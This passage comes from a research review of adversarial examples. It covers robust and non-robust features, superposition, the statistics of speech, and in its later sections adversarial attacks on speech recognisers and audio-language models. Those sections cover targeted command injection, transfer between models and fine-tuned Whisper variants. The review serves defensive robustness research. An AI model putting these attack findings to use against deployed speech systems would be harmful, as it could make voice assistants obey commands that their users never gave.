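Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned almost nothing about the correct classes. An attack can therefore succeed without using features of the target class that other networks share. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs. They may still contain features, though, because the method makes ten networks keep giving the correct answer. This can strengthen fragile features of the original class, which would help a new network learn the shifted labels.

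Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile on data with no fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost every test picture. Fitting wrong labels makes the network's output change steeply, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

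Engstrom and colleagues respond that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that removing the bugs would leave the fragile features in place. This weaker claim is consistent with Nakkiran's experiments, but it does not specify how much of the vulnerability comes from each cause.

### Features that other training methods ignore

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful no matter how a network learns. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the method of Ilyas and colleagues, then used them to train networks in four ways. One was supervised learning. The other three were self-supervised, so the networks learned without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and the third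 method trains a diffusion model.

Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original pictures. With contrastive learning, the ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.43 for non-robust ones. In the worst of the four cases, the ratios were 0.79 and 0.31, respectively. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 under supervised learning but only 0.07 under contrastive learning.

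Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when those networks had the same design.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it, because their definition concerns only whether a feature predicts the label. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it represent a faint pattern, however well that pattern predicts the class. The results show that the data alone do not determine which fragile patterns a network will use.

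### Features that share directions inside a network

Some researchers place the cause in how networks store features. A layer with m numbers can represent more than m features if it gives each one a direction and lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition. If the layer's state is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction (with length 1), then reading off feature j gives

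vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other features.

Interference is the total amount that other features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It is usually small because few features are active in any one picture, but an attacker can activate many at once. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of the others by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the first feature's reading.

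Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains several numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers, with m smaller than k, and then scores the classes. The ℓ2 attack that most increases class t's score relative to class s's is proportional to

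Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W is the compressing matrix, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. That is weak evidence by itself, because in a linear network the search follows almost the same gradient.

A better test was to remove the compression by setting m equal to k. The network then gave each class its own direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With m fixed, robustness fell as the number of classes rose.

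Correlations in the inputs determined which attacks transferred. Features that are often active together tend to take directions that interfere less. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

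Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final class scores. They compared each attack's effect on the scores of the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In models without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

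The narrowest CIFAR-10 networks were 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the widest, so the strongest results come from unusual networks. Some attacks also still succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes, where the overlaps explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers, they found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced both. For ImageNet networks, they measured superposition only indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's state from a few active features. These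 worked better on more robust networks.

That result fits both explanations, superposition and fragile features in the data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the space. The experiment with shifted labels also fits both explanations, since Gorton and Lewis propose that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features.

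Superposition would probably not be the main cause if image networks stayed just as fragile after someone removed the interference from all their layers, but no one yet knows how to remove it. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier is fragile even though it computes only one score and so nothing shares a direction.

### The spacing of hidden representations

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, blame the way that standard training arranges pictures inside a network. They trained each layer separately and kept the ratio

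(distance between pictures of different classes) / (distance between pictures of the same class)

close to a chosen value slightly above 1, using squared distances between the layer's outputs. Each layer also had to support classification through a temporary set of random output weights.

On MNIST and on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, these networks were about as accurate as standard networks, and their accuracy fell more slowly under attack. Deeper layers were more robust. The variances of the representations also fell faster along the later principal directions than in standard networks, which Ren and colleagues interpret as a smoother response to small changes.

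The evidence is preliminary because Ren and colleagues used small, fully connected networks and attacked them with only random noise and the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. A one-step attack can miss a nearby adversarial example if the gradient at the starting point is misleading. The explanation would lose most of its support if AutoAttack removed the advantage, or if networks with the same spacing differed widely in robustness.

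### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

A robust classifier might exist, and the data might be sufficient to identify it, but finding it could take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that this can happen and argues that a shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the failure to find robust classifiers. Choosing among N candidate classifiers takes a number of examples roughly proportional to log N, so even an exponentially large set of candidates requires only a moderate number of examples. Testing every candidate, however, could take exponential time.

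A hard task can be built from an isotropic Gaussian by choosing a few directions at random and hiding two well-separated classes along them. Many of the averages that a learner could measure are the same for both classes as for the original Gaussian. An extra coordinate carries a weak signal of the label, which makes ordinary classification easy, but an attacker can erase that signal. Any method that uses only approximate averages over the data, as most standard training methods do, then needs exponentially many steps to learn a robust classifier.

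*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced this restriction on methods with a standard assumption in cryptography. One class consists of random bits, and the other of bits from a generator with a secret key. Anyone with the key can separate the classes efficiently, and a robust classifier can withstand changes comparable in size to the inputs. Without the key, no efficient learner can do much better than chance on every task of this kind. Again, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes only the non-robust task easy.

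Ilyas and colleagues point out that this extra coordinate is itself a non-robust feature, so the hardness results explain why a learner might rely on fragile features even when robust ones exist. But both tasks were designed to hide the robust pattern, and nothing suggests that the shape of a dog is similarly hidden in photographs. Adversarial training already finds partly robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, although hardness could still explain the remaining gap in robustness. A training method that closed most of that gap with an ordinary amount of computation would count strongly against this explanation.

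## The distribution of speech

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns photographs. Recorded speech has a different structure, much of which comes from the way people produce it.

### Sources, resonances and articulators

Speech is usually approximated as a source of sound filtered by the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose). For a vowel, the source is a train of pulses from the vibrating vocal folds. It has energy at a fundamental frequency, such as 100 Hz, and at whole-number multiples of it, called harmonics. For "s" or "f", the source is the noise of turbulent air. The vocal tract resonates at certain frequencies, called formants, and strengthens the parts of the source near them. Moving the tongue, jaw and lips shifts the formants, which makes "ee" sound different from "ah".

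The vocal tract moves slowly and in few ways. *A low-dimensional dynamical basis for tongue shape control* (2026) cites a model by Harshman and colleagues that describes tongue shapes for vowels with two factors common to all speakers. Lee, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *ARTI-6*, rebuild intelligible speech from six measurements of the tract. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (2024) represents speech with 14 channels of 50 values per second each, which is 700 numbers per second, compared with 16,000 samples per second in the audio.

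Speech therefore looks like the output of the smooth generator in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, with the vocal tract's positions as latent variables. But a small change in these variables can change the waveform a great deal. If a speaker's pitch rises from 100 to 101 Hz, the speech sounds almost the same, but half a second later the fundamental is half a cycle ahead of where it would have been, and so is inverted. The theorem's constant L must be large to allow for this, which makes the bound weak.

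Speech waveforms do not lie on a low-dimensional surface, even if a few dimensions describe the articulation. The noise in an "s" is different every time, and six slowly changing articulatory parameters cannot specify it.

### Heavy tails and changing variance

If recordings were Gaussian, each sample would follow a normal distribution. Gazor and Zhang (2003), in *Speech probability distribution*, tested four candidates and found that samples recorded while someone is talking follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Over tens of seconds, according to Jensen, Batina and colleagues (2005), in *A Study of the Distribution of Time-Domain Speech Samples*, earlier work found a good fit with the two-sided gamma distribution

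p(x) ∝ |x|^(−1/2) exp(−√3|x|/(2σ)),

whose peak is sharper and whose tails are heavier still.

Jensen and colleagues compared these distributions on about 20 minutes of speech by 37 people from TIMIT, a standard collection of American English sentences. Within single speech sounds, the Laplace distribution fitted best for stretches of 20 to 200 milliseconds, and the Gaussian for shorter ones. At 20 milliseconds, the Gaussian fitted better for sounds such as "f", "m" and "w", but much worse for stops such as "t", which begin with a sudden burst. The evidence for short stretches is limited, because in their first comparison the average test result rejected none of the distributions for stretches below 200 milliseconds.

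Changes in loudness can produce heavy tails even if speech is Gaussian at every moment. Suppose half of a recording is speech with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half is pauses with a standard deviation of 0.01. The overall standard deviation is 0.71, so four standard deviations is 2.83. Samples in the pauses practically never exceed 2.83 in absolute value, but 0.47% of the speech samples do. That is 0.23% of the whole recording, 37 times the share for a Gaussian with the same variance.

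| Distribution (all with the same variance) | Samples beyond four standard deviations | Number per second at 16 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.006% | 1 |
| Half speech, half pauses | 0.23% | 37 |
| Laplace | 0.35% | 56 |
| Two-sided gamma | 0.85% | 136 |

The single Gaussian is just as wrong near zero. It puts 8% of samples within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, compared with 53% for the mixture.

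Real speech has many levels of loudness, so it is roughly a Gaussian scale mixture, like filter responses in photographs. If its variance followed an exponential distribution, the mixture would be exactly Laplacian. In a second test that supports this view, Jensen and colleagues measured how strongly each frequency was present at successive moments within one speech sound. The distribution of these strengths was generally closest to Gaussian. The researchers suggest that others found heavier tails because they pooled data from longer stretches of speech and several speakers.

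Changing variance may not fully explain why speech is non-Gaussian. Engineers commonly model a sound's spectrum over short periods as Gaussian, but *A Power-Weighted Noncentral Complex Gaussian Distribution* (2026) notes that this model may not suit heavy-tailed speech. In *Estimation of the Probability Distribution of Spectral Fine Structure*, Bäckström (2017) argues for a mixture with separate components for voiced and unvoiced sounds, and reports that components with an adjustable shape fit better than Gaussian ones.

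Whether the budget is absolute or relative to loudness also matters for the concentration theorems. If a classifier's errors were all among the loudest recordings, quiet ones would be far from any error in absolute terms. A budget relative to each recording's loudness, like the one Carlini and Wagner used, removes that protection.

### The spectrum and slow changes in loudness

Speech has most of its energy at low frequencies. *The Efficient Coding of Speech*, a comparison of seven languages, cites a general finding that the average power of speech falls with frequency f as 1/f. Neighbouring samples are therefore correlated, and the data vary much more in some directions than in others, so an isotropic Gaussian cannot describe them.

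A sample from a Gaussian with the same spectrum as speech would sound like steady noise. In a vowel, each closing of the vocal folds produces a sharp pulse in which many harmonics line up. The covariance does not capture this alignment, just as it does not capture the alignment that forms edges in photographs.

Loudness also varies over much longer periods than a single sound. Voss and Clarke (1975), in *"1/f Noise" in Music and Speech*, squared the signal from a news-and-talk radio station, kept only its slow changes, and averaged their spectrum over about 12 hours. The spectrum was roughly proportional to 1/f down to the lowest frequency they measured, 0.0005 Hz, which implies correlations over at least five minutes. Pitch, which they estimated from how often the signal crossed zero, had only two characteristic times, about 0.1 seconds, the length of a speech sound, and about 100 seconds,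 the length of time one announcer talks.

Khatami, Wöhr and colleagues (2018), in *Origins of scale invariance in vocalization sequences and speech*, found a different pattern in five minutes of a BBC *Hamlet*. The spectrum of its loudness was flat at low frequencies and fell as 1/f² at higher ones. They explained this with a model in which speech is a series of rectangular pulses with random heights, durations and starting times. The abrupt starts and stops produce the 1/f² part, which begins at about

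1/(π × root-mean-square duration of a pulse).

For pulses of 0.2 seconds, this is 1.6 Hz. The model treats the pulses as independent, so it cannot produce correlations over minutes. The correlations over minutes in the radio signal may come partly from changes of speaker and programme. *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech* reports a 1/f trend for one person reading 25 sentences, with peaks between 2 and 7 Hz, roughly the rate of syllables.

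The results that count changed coordinates assume that coordinates are independent, and both patterns violate this assumption. If a sample is in the middle of a loud word, samples thousands of positions away are likely to be loud too.

### Sparse codes

Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, described sounds as sums of short wave shapes, called kernels. Each kernel has an exact starting time τ and a strength s, so the waveform is

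x(t) = Σ sᵢφᵢ(t − τᵢ) + a small remainder,

where φᵢ is the shape of the i-th kernel. They adapted the shapes to natural sounds so that the code would be efficient. In an earlier paper, *Learning Efficient Auditory Codes Using Spikes Predicts Cochlear Filters* (2004), they reported that such a code was far more efficient than conventional ones, and that the learned kernels closely resembled the filters of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates frequencies. Lecture slides from UC San Diego (2018) compare the kernels with filters measured in cats, and include a set learned from TIMIT speech.

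Stilp and Assgari (2015) object that the speech analyses behind this idea used only American English. *The Efficient Coding of Speech* found a similar relation between the centre frequency and bandwidth of efficient filters in the seven languages it studied, although the slope varied with each language's share of consonants.

This kind of code works because, at any moment, most kernels are absent and a few are strong. This sparsity, like the heavy-tailed filter responses in photographs, is evidence that speech is not Gaussian, whatever the covariance, but it doesn't show how close recordings are to inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

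### Decibels and audibility

Researchers usually give the size of a change to a recording in decibels. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, use the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖),

where ‖x‖ and ‖δ‖ are the ℓ2 lengths of the recording and the change. At 20 dB the change is a tenth as long as the recording, and at 40 dB a hundredth. A higher ratio means a smaller change.

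Carlini and Wagner's figure of −31 dB compares the peak of the adversarial change with the peak of the recording. It can differ widely from the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares root-mean-square values, because speech has heavy tails. Suppose the loudest sample of a recording is ten times its root-mean-square value. If a change with a peak of −31 dB reaches that peak at every sample, its SNR is only 11 dB.

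ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances do not track what people hear, because they are very sensitive to phase shifts that the ear largely does not detect. Inverting a waveform produces a change with twice the norm of the original, an SNR of −6 dB, yet the result sounds the same. Delaying a 500 Hz tone by one millisecond also inverts its waveform.

A small change can also be easy to hear. At 40 dB, an attacker could put the whole change into a single hundredth of a second of silence in a five-second recording, where it would be only 13 dB fainter than the recording's average level and would probably be audible as a click. The same energy might be inaudible under a loud vowel, because a loud sound masks, or hides, fainter ones close to it in time and frequency. Hearing is also more sensitive at some frequencies than at others, so two tones of equal amplitude can differ in loudness.

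Changes of the same length can also affect speech recognisers very differently. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues added either the babble of many voices or one competing talker to recordings, both at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The babble raised the share of words that two recognisers got wrong by 11 percentage points, and the single talker raised it by 46.

### Classes with the same mean

In the Gaussian tasks of Schmidt and colleagues, the two classes have opposite means, but speech sounds do not differ in this way. *Phoneme Classification in High-Dimensional Linear Feature Domains* (Ager, Cvetković and Sollich, 2013) studies phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, as raw waveforms. Since a waveform x and its negative −x sound alike, the paper gives every class a mean of zero and distinguishes the classes by their covariances.

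If a recording x and its negation −x are equally likely within each class, a classifier that takes the sign of w·x is right only half the time, whatever w is, even with no attack. But the task may still have a very robust solution. Suppose all the energy is below 2,000 Hz in one class and above it in the other. A classifier that compares the energy in the two bands is always right, and an attacker needs a change with about 71% of the recording's norm to make the two energies equal.

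Ager and colleagues tested classifiers on six phonemes, with about 1,000 examples of each, in white noise. At an SNR of 6 dB, where the noise vector had half the norm of the speech vector, a classifier adapted to that noise level had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 83.3% for guessing. They regard such tests as indirect evidence of how well the classes are separated. The tests are weak evidence about attacks, however, because each segment had 1,024 samples, so the noise typically moved it by only 1/64 of its norm along any direction fixed in advance.

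### Intrinsic dimension

Ager and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each phoneme from 64-millisecond segments, scaled to the same length. The estimates were typically around 10 for sounds such as "m" and much higher for "f", whose source is noise. They ranged from about 10 to 60, well below the 1,024 samples in each segment and the number of principal directions that hold 90% of the energy.

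These figures may be too low, as similar estimates for images often are. To see how many examples would be enough, Ager and colleagues drew random points on spheres of known dimension. About 1,000 points adequately covered a five-dimensional sphere but were too few for a sphere with as many dimensions as the phonemes seemed to have. The number needed grew roughly fourfold with each added dimension. At that rate, 10 dimensions would take about a million examples and 60 would take about 10³⁶.

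Recent work measures dimension inside speech models instead of in the recordings. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour estimate to two models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, using 918 recordings. The estimated dimension typically fell from early layers to late ones and generally rose when they perturbed the recordings. They describe the estimate as a measure of complexity around a point, not of the dimension of a whole surface. They also chose the number of neighbours partly to make the rise large, so the exact size of the rise means little. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also estimates dimension within models, and *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) defines a dimension and a radius for each class of speech inside a recogniser. None of these figures gives the dimension of speech itself, because a network can discard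 or distort directions in the waveform.

### Concentration and class separation

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no estimate of the concentration function h for speech, and no measurement of the distances between speech classes like the one Yang and colleagues made for images. The searches did not use the term "localisation" or cover learned densities like those of Guth and colleagues, and they could have missed work published only in journals.

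Researchers could try both the sampling method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and the half-spaces of Prescott and colleagues on recordings of equal duration, since both apply to any distribution. Distances between classes would be even harder to interpret than for images, because differences in timing and phase can make two recordings of the same word as far apart as two unrelated recordings.

A rough calculation, not taken from any paper, shows what such a measurement might settle. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of recordings wrong, and the attacker's budget is an SNR of 30 dB. If one-second recordings followed an isotropic Gaussian in 16,000 dimensions, at least 95% of them would be within reach of an error. If they instead followed a Gaussian whose power falls as 1/f between 100 and 8,000 Hz, the largest standard deviation in any direction would be about four times as large, and the guaranteed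 minimum would drop to 8%.

The guarantee rises to 41% for five-second recordings and 97% for twenty-second ones, because a longer recording spreads its energy over more frequencies. A Gaussian model with a realistic spectrum therefore implies that classifiers of long recordings must be fragile at this budget. The corresponding model of CIFAR-10 pictures does not imply the same for image classifiers at common ℓ2 budgets.

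Heavy tails could weaken this conclusion. If the strength of the lowest wave followed a Laplace distribution, only 19% of five-second recordings, instead of 41%, would lie inside or within reach of a half-space containing 1% of them. Counting real recordings near such half-spaces would show whether the distribution of speech allows classifiers to be robust to perturbations as large as those attackers use.

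## Adversarial examples for speech recognisers

Since concentration and class distances have not been measured for speech, most of the evidence comes from attacks on speech recognisers. An attacker who has a recogniser's weights can nearly always succeed, as with an undefended image classifier. The main difference from images is that attacks transfer less often between models. A recording that makes one recogniser output a chosen sentence usually fails to do so on another, even if both were trained on the same speech.

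### From a recording to a sentence

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. A speech recogniser turns a recording of any length into a sentence of any length. DeepSpeech, the network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, does this in three steps:

1. A fixed calculation divides each second of sound into 50 frames and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), that describe its spectrum roughly as people hear it.
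2. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, gives each frame a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank symbol.
3. A decoder searches for the most probable sentence. It merges repeated letters and then removes blanks, so the labels a, a, b, blank, blank, b spell "abb".

The probability of a sentence is

P(sentence) = Σ P(π₁) × P(π₂) × … × P(π_N),

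where the sum covers every way π of labelling the N frames that spells the sentence.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes another stage, the language model, which uses the probability of word sequences to choose between words that sound alike.

An attack has to work through all these stages at once. Carlini and Wagner made their changes fainter by assuming the simplest decoder, which takes the most probable label in each frame. This lowered the average peak of the changes from −31 dB to −38 dB. With a decoder that compares many candidate sentences, the output often moved closer to the target sentence but did not match it exactly.

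An untargeted attack only has to make the transcription wrong, and one misspelt word is enough. A targeted attack has to make the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose. Researchers usually measure errors with the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcription. Added words can push it above 100%.

### Attacks with access to the weights

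Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack succeeded on all their recordings, with changes between −15 and −45 dB in 95% of cases. Each extra character in the chosen sentence required a change about 0.1 dB louder, while longer recordings were easier to attack. Silence was the easiest target, and changes below −45 dB could make DeepSpeech output nothing. Turning clips of classical music into chosen sentences required louder changes, averaging −20 dB.

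The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues could make a transcription wrong but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first along the direction of the gradient, then stopped falling well before DeepSpeech output the sentence. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that recognisers are less linear than image classifiers. Even when an attack did produce the chosen sentence, random noise too faint to disturb ordinary transcriptions could remove it. To prevent this, the attacker had to allow for noise in advance and make the change to the audio about 10 dB louder.

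Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a more recent recogniser, and hid the changes under louder sounds. All 1,000 attacks produced the chosen sentence. The team then ran listening tests with 80 people recruited online, and excluded three who failed simple checks.

| Question | Unchanged recording | Qin and colleagues' attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
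| Is this recording identical to the original? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

When people heard the original and the masked version together, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the masked changes were very hard to notice but not perfectly hidden. The final stage of this attack limited the change only by its audibility, so a theorem that assumes a limit on the change's ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm does not directly cover it.

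Neither attack worked in simulations of a recording played aloud in a room. Qin and colleagues made versions that succeeded in about half of the simulated tests, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for clean recordings in the same listening test.

### Chosen sentences that do not transfer

Carlini and Wagner left open whether their examples would fool other recognisers. In *SoK*, a survey with new experiments, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested this under conditions that should have favoured transfer. They trained copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings, changing only the random seed. They then chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them to be transcribed as commands such as "open the door".

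Carlini and Wagner's attack produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, and a second method produced about 240,000. None of them made another copy output the chosen command, or even include it among its ten most probable transcriptions. Using the same random seed for every copy did not help. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so even copies with identical settings end up with different decision boundaries.

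For comparison, in Nakkiran's experiments with CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network 52% to 82% of the time.

Abdullah and colleagues also tried a much easier task, replacing the target command with the transcription that the attacked model ranked second most likely, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb".

| Target | Transfer at low distortion | Transfer at high distortion |
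|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcription | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcription | 3.0% | 31% |

The attacks can therefore transfer if the new sentence is close to the old one and the change to the audio is large. The zero for commands counts only recordings that produced the exact command, so the other copies may still have transcribed some recordings incorrectly.

### Output, architecture and attack method

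Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of the limited transfer by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. With DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for one-second recordings of the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings and tested whether targeted attacks on one copy worked on the others.

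| Change to the experiment | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Handwritten digits instead of spoken ones | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of one per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

Changing the output to one label per recording increased transfer the most, making it almost complete for the same spoken digits. Speaker recognition systems that identify a voice regardless of the words also output a single label, and Abdullah and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted attacks transferred between such systems.

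The result for handwritten digits suggests that speech is not inherently harder to attack in this way than images are. But it is weak evidence, because the experiment unrolled each picture into a single line of pixels and processed it as if it were sound.

If each digit had to transfer separately, at 42% per digit, all four would transfer 0.42⁴ = 3% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. (This calculation and the next are not from the paper.) At the same rate per word, a three-word command would transfer 7% of the time, but none of the 2,253 recordings aimed at "open the door" in the DeepSpeech experiment did, so sentence length explains only part of the failure. DeepSpeech's far larger vocabulary and more complex network probably also made transfer less likely.

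Chen and colleagues instead blame the attack for the failure to transfer, arguing that the earlier perturbations were overfitted to DeepSpeech and contained only weak features of the target sentence. They report that their own adversarial recordings, made with a gradient-based attack, transferred from DeepSpeech to commercial recognisers, including Microsoft's. This shows that transfer is possible, but they used selected commands, so it does not show how often an arbitrary sentence would transfer.

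Another possibility is that precise targets are harder to transfer for any kind of data. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested this by making image targets more precise and speech targets less precise. On CIFAR-10, they made a network rank several wrong classes in a chosen order. Transfer was above 30% when they specified only the top class, but fell close to the 10% expected by chance as they specified more. The attacked network still gave the chosen order more than 95% of the time. For speech, they asked only for the word "But" at the start of an otherwise unchanged transcription. This transferred between five small recognisers 18% of the time on average.

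### Recognisers with self-supervised pretraining

Many newer recognisers first learn from recordings without transcriptions, for example by predicting hidden parts of the sound, and then learn to transcribe. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) compared seven recognisers and found that this self-supervised pretraining affects how well targeted attacks transfer. The attacks hardly transferred between recognisers without it, but between some versions of wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained model, the output after a transferred attack matched about 40% to 50% of the attacker's chosen sentence.

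Olivier and colleagues followed this up with a stronger attack. They altered 85 recordings, at an SNR of 30 dB, to fool two pretrained models together, then tested these recordings on 12 other recognisers.

| Recognisers attacked | Match with the chosen sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six, pretrained on similar recordings | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two, pretrained on different or more varied recordings | 20–22% | 100% |
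| Four, without self-supervised pretraining | 6–7.5% | 63–91% |

(Here the match is 100% minus the word error rate measured against the chosen sentence, and the last column is capped at 100%.)

The last row shows how much the result depends on the attacker's aim. The recognisers without pretraining almost never output the attacker's chosen words, but they transcribed most of the spoken words incorrectly. Three of the four had word error rates of only 2% to 4% on the original recordings.

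To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 without it. Attacks on pretrained versions achieved a match of roughly 25% to 46% on other pretrained versions, this time measured in characters instead of words, but at most 11% on versions without pretraining. Two unrelated sentences typically match by 15% to 20%, so the attacks transferred only partially between pretrained versions and showed no sign of transferring to versions without pretraining. The lower accuracy of the versions without pretraining does not explain the difference, since a pretrained version with about the same word error rate, 11%, was still vulnerable.

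In these experiments, whether an attack transferred depended on both the attack and how the models were trained. Attacks on wav2vec 2.0 lost nearly all their ability to transfer without regularisation, which keeps an attack from overfitting to one network. But even regularised attacks did not transfer to recognisers that had not been pretrained.

Olivier and colleagues propose that pretrained models share more features. Speech is highly redundant, so a network that only has to transcribe it can ignore much of the information, and two networks may use different parts. A network that has to predict the sound itself must learn more of these features. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the features overlap. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples for images transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, whereas attacks on speech models transferred partially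 even between models with different self-supervised objectives.

### Attacks that only disrupt transcription

Untargeted attacks transferred between recognisers before self-supervised models became common. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) describes a single perturbation, computed on DeepSpeech, that disrupts the transcription of many recordings. Depending on the perturbation's size, it succeeded on 72% to 89% of new recordings for DeepSpeech and on 27% to 63% for WaveNet, which has a different architecture.

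*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) reports an attack that alters speech using signal processing rather than a network's gradient. Altered recordings made to fool the most resistant recogniser, a Google model for telephone speech, also fooled each of the other models at least 42% of the time. The original speech may have made the attack easier, however. Olivier and Raj found that a version of the attack had little effect on clear audiobook recordings at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB, and suggested that it works best on speech that is already difficult to recognise.

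### Whisper and other recent models

Whisper, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of transcribed speech, handles accents and background noise much better than DeepSpeech did. According to *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), it is still highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, and robustness to natural noise does not guarantee robustness to attacks. Whisper outputs a marker when a transcription is complete. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) discusses attacks that trigger this marker too early, which cuts the transcription short or leaves it empty. As with DeepSpeech, suppressing speech seems to require much less control than producing a particular sentence.

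Audio-language models, which take sound as input and reply in text or speech, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples when the attacker has their weights. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports that compressing the audio, resampling it or adding noise weakens the attack but does not reliably stop it.

Transfer has become a practical problem mainly because many organisations start from the same public models. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Whisper, one version of wav2vec 2.0, and the multilingual recogniser MMS on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed untargeted attacks on the original public models, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and applied these attacks unchanged to the fine-tuned models.

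| Training of the fine-tuned model | Word error rate, unchanged recordings | Word error rate, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Attacks still worked even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Abdullah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that fine-tuned models might be an exception to their findings, because fine-tuning may not move a network's decision boundaries far.

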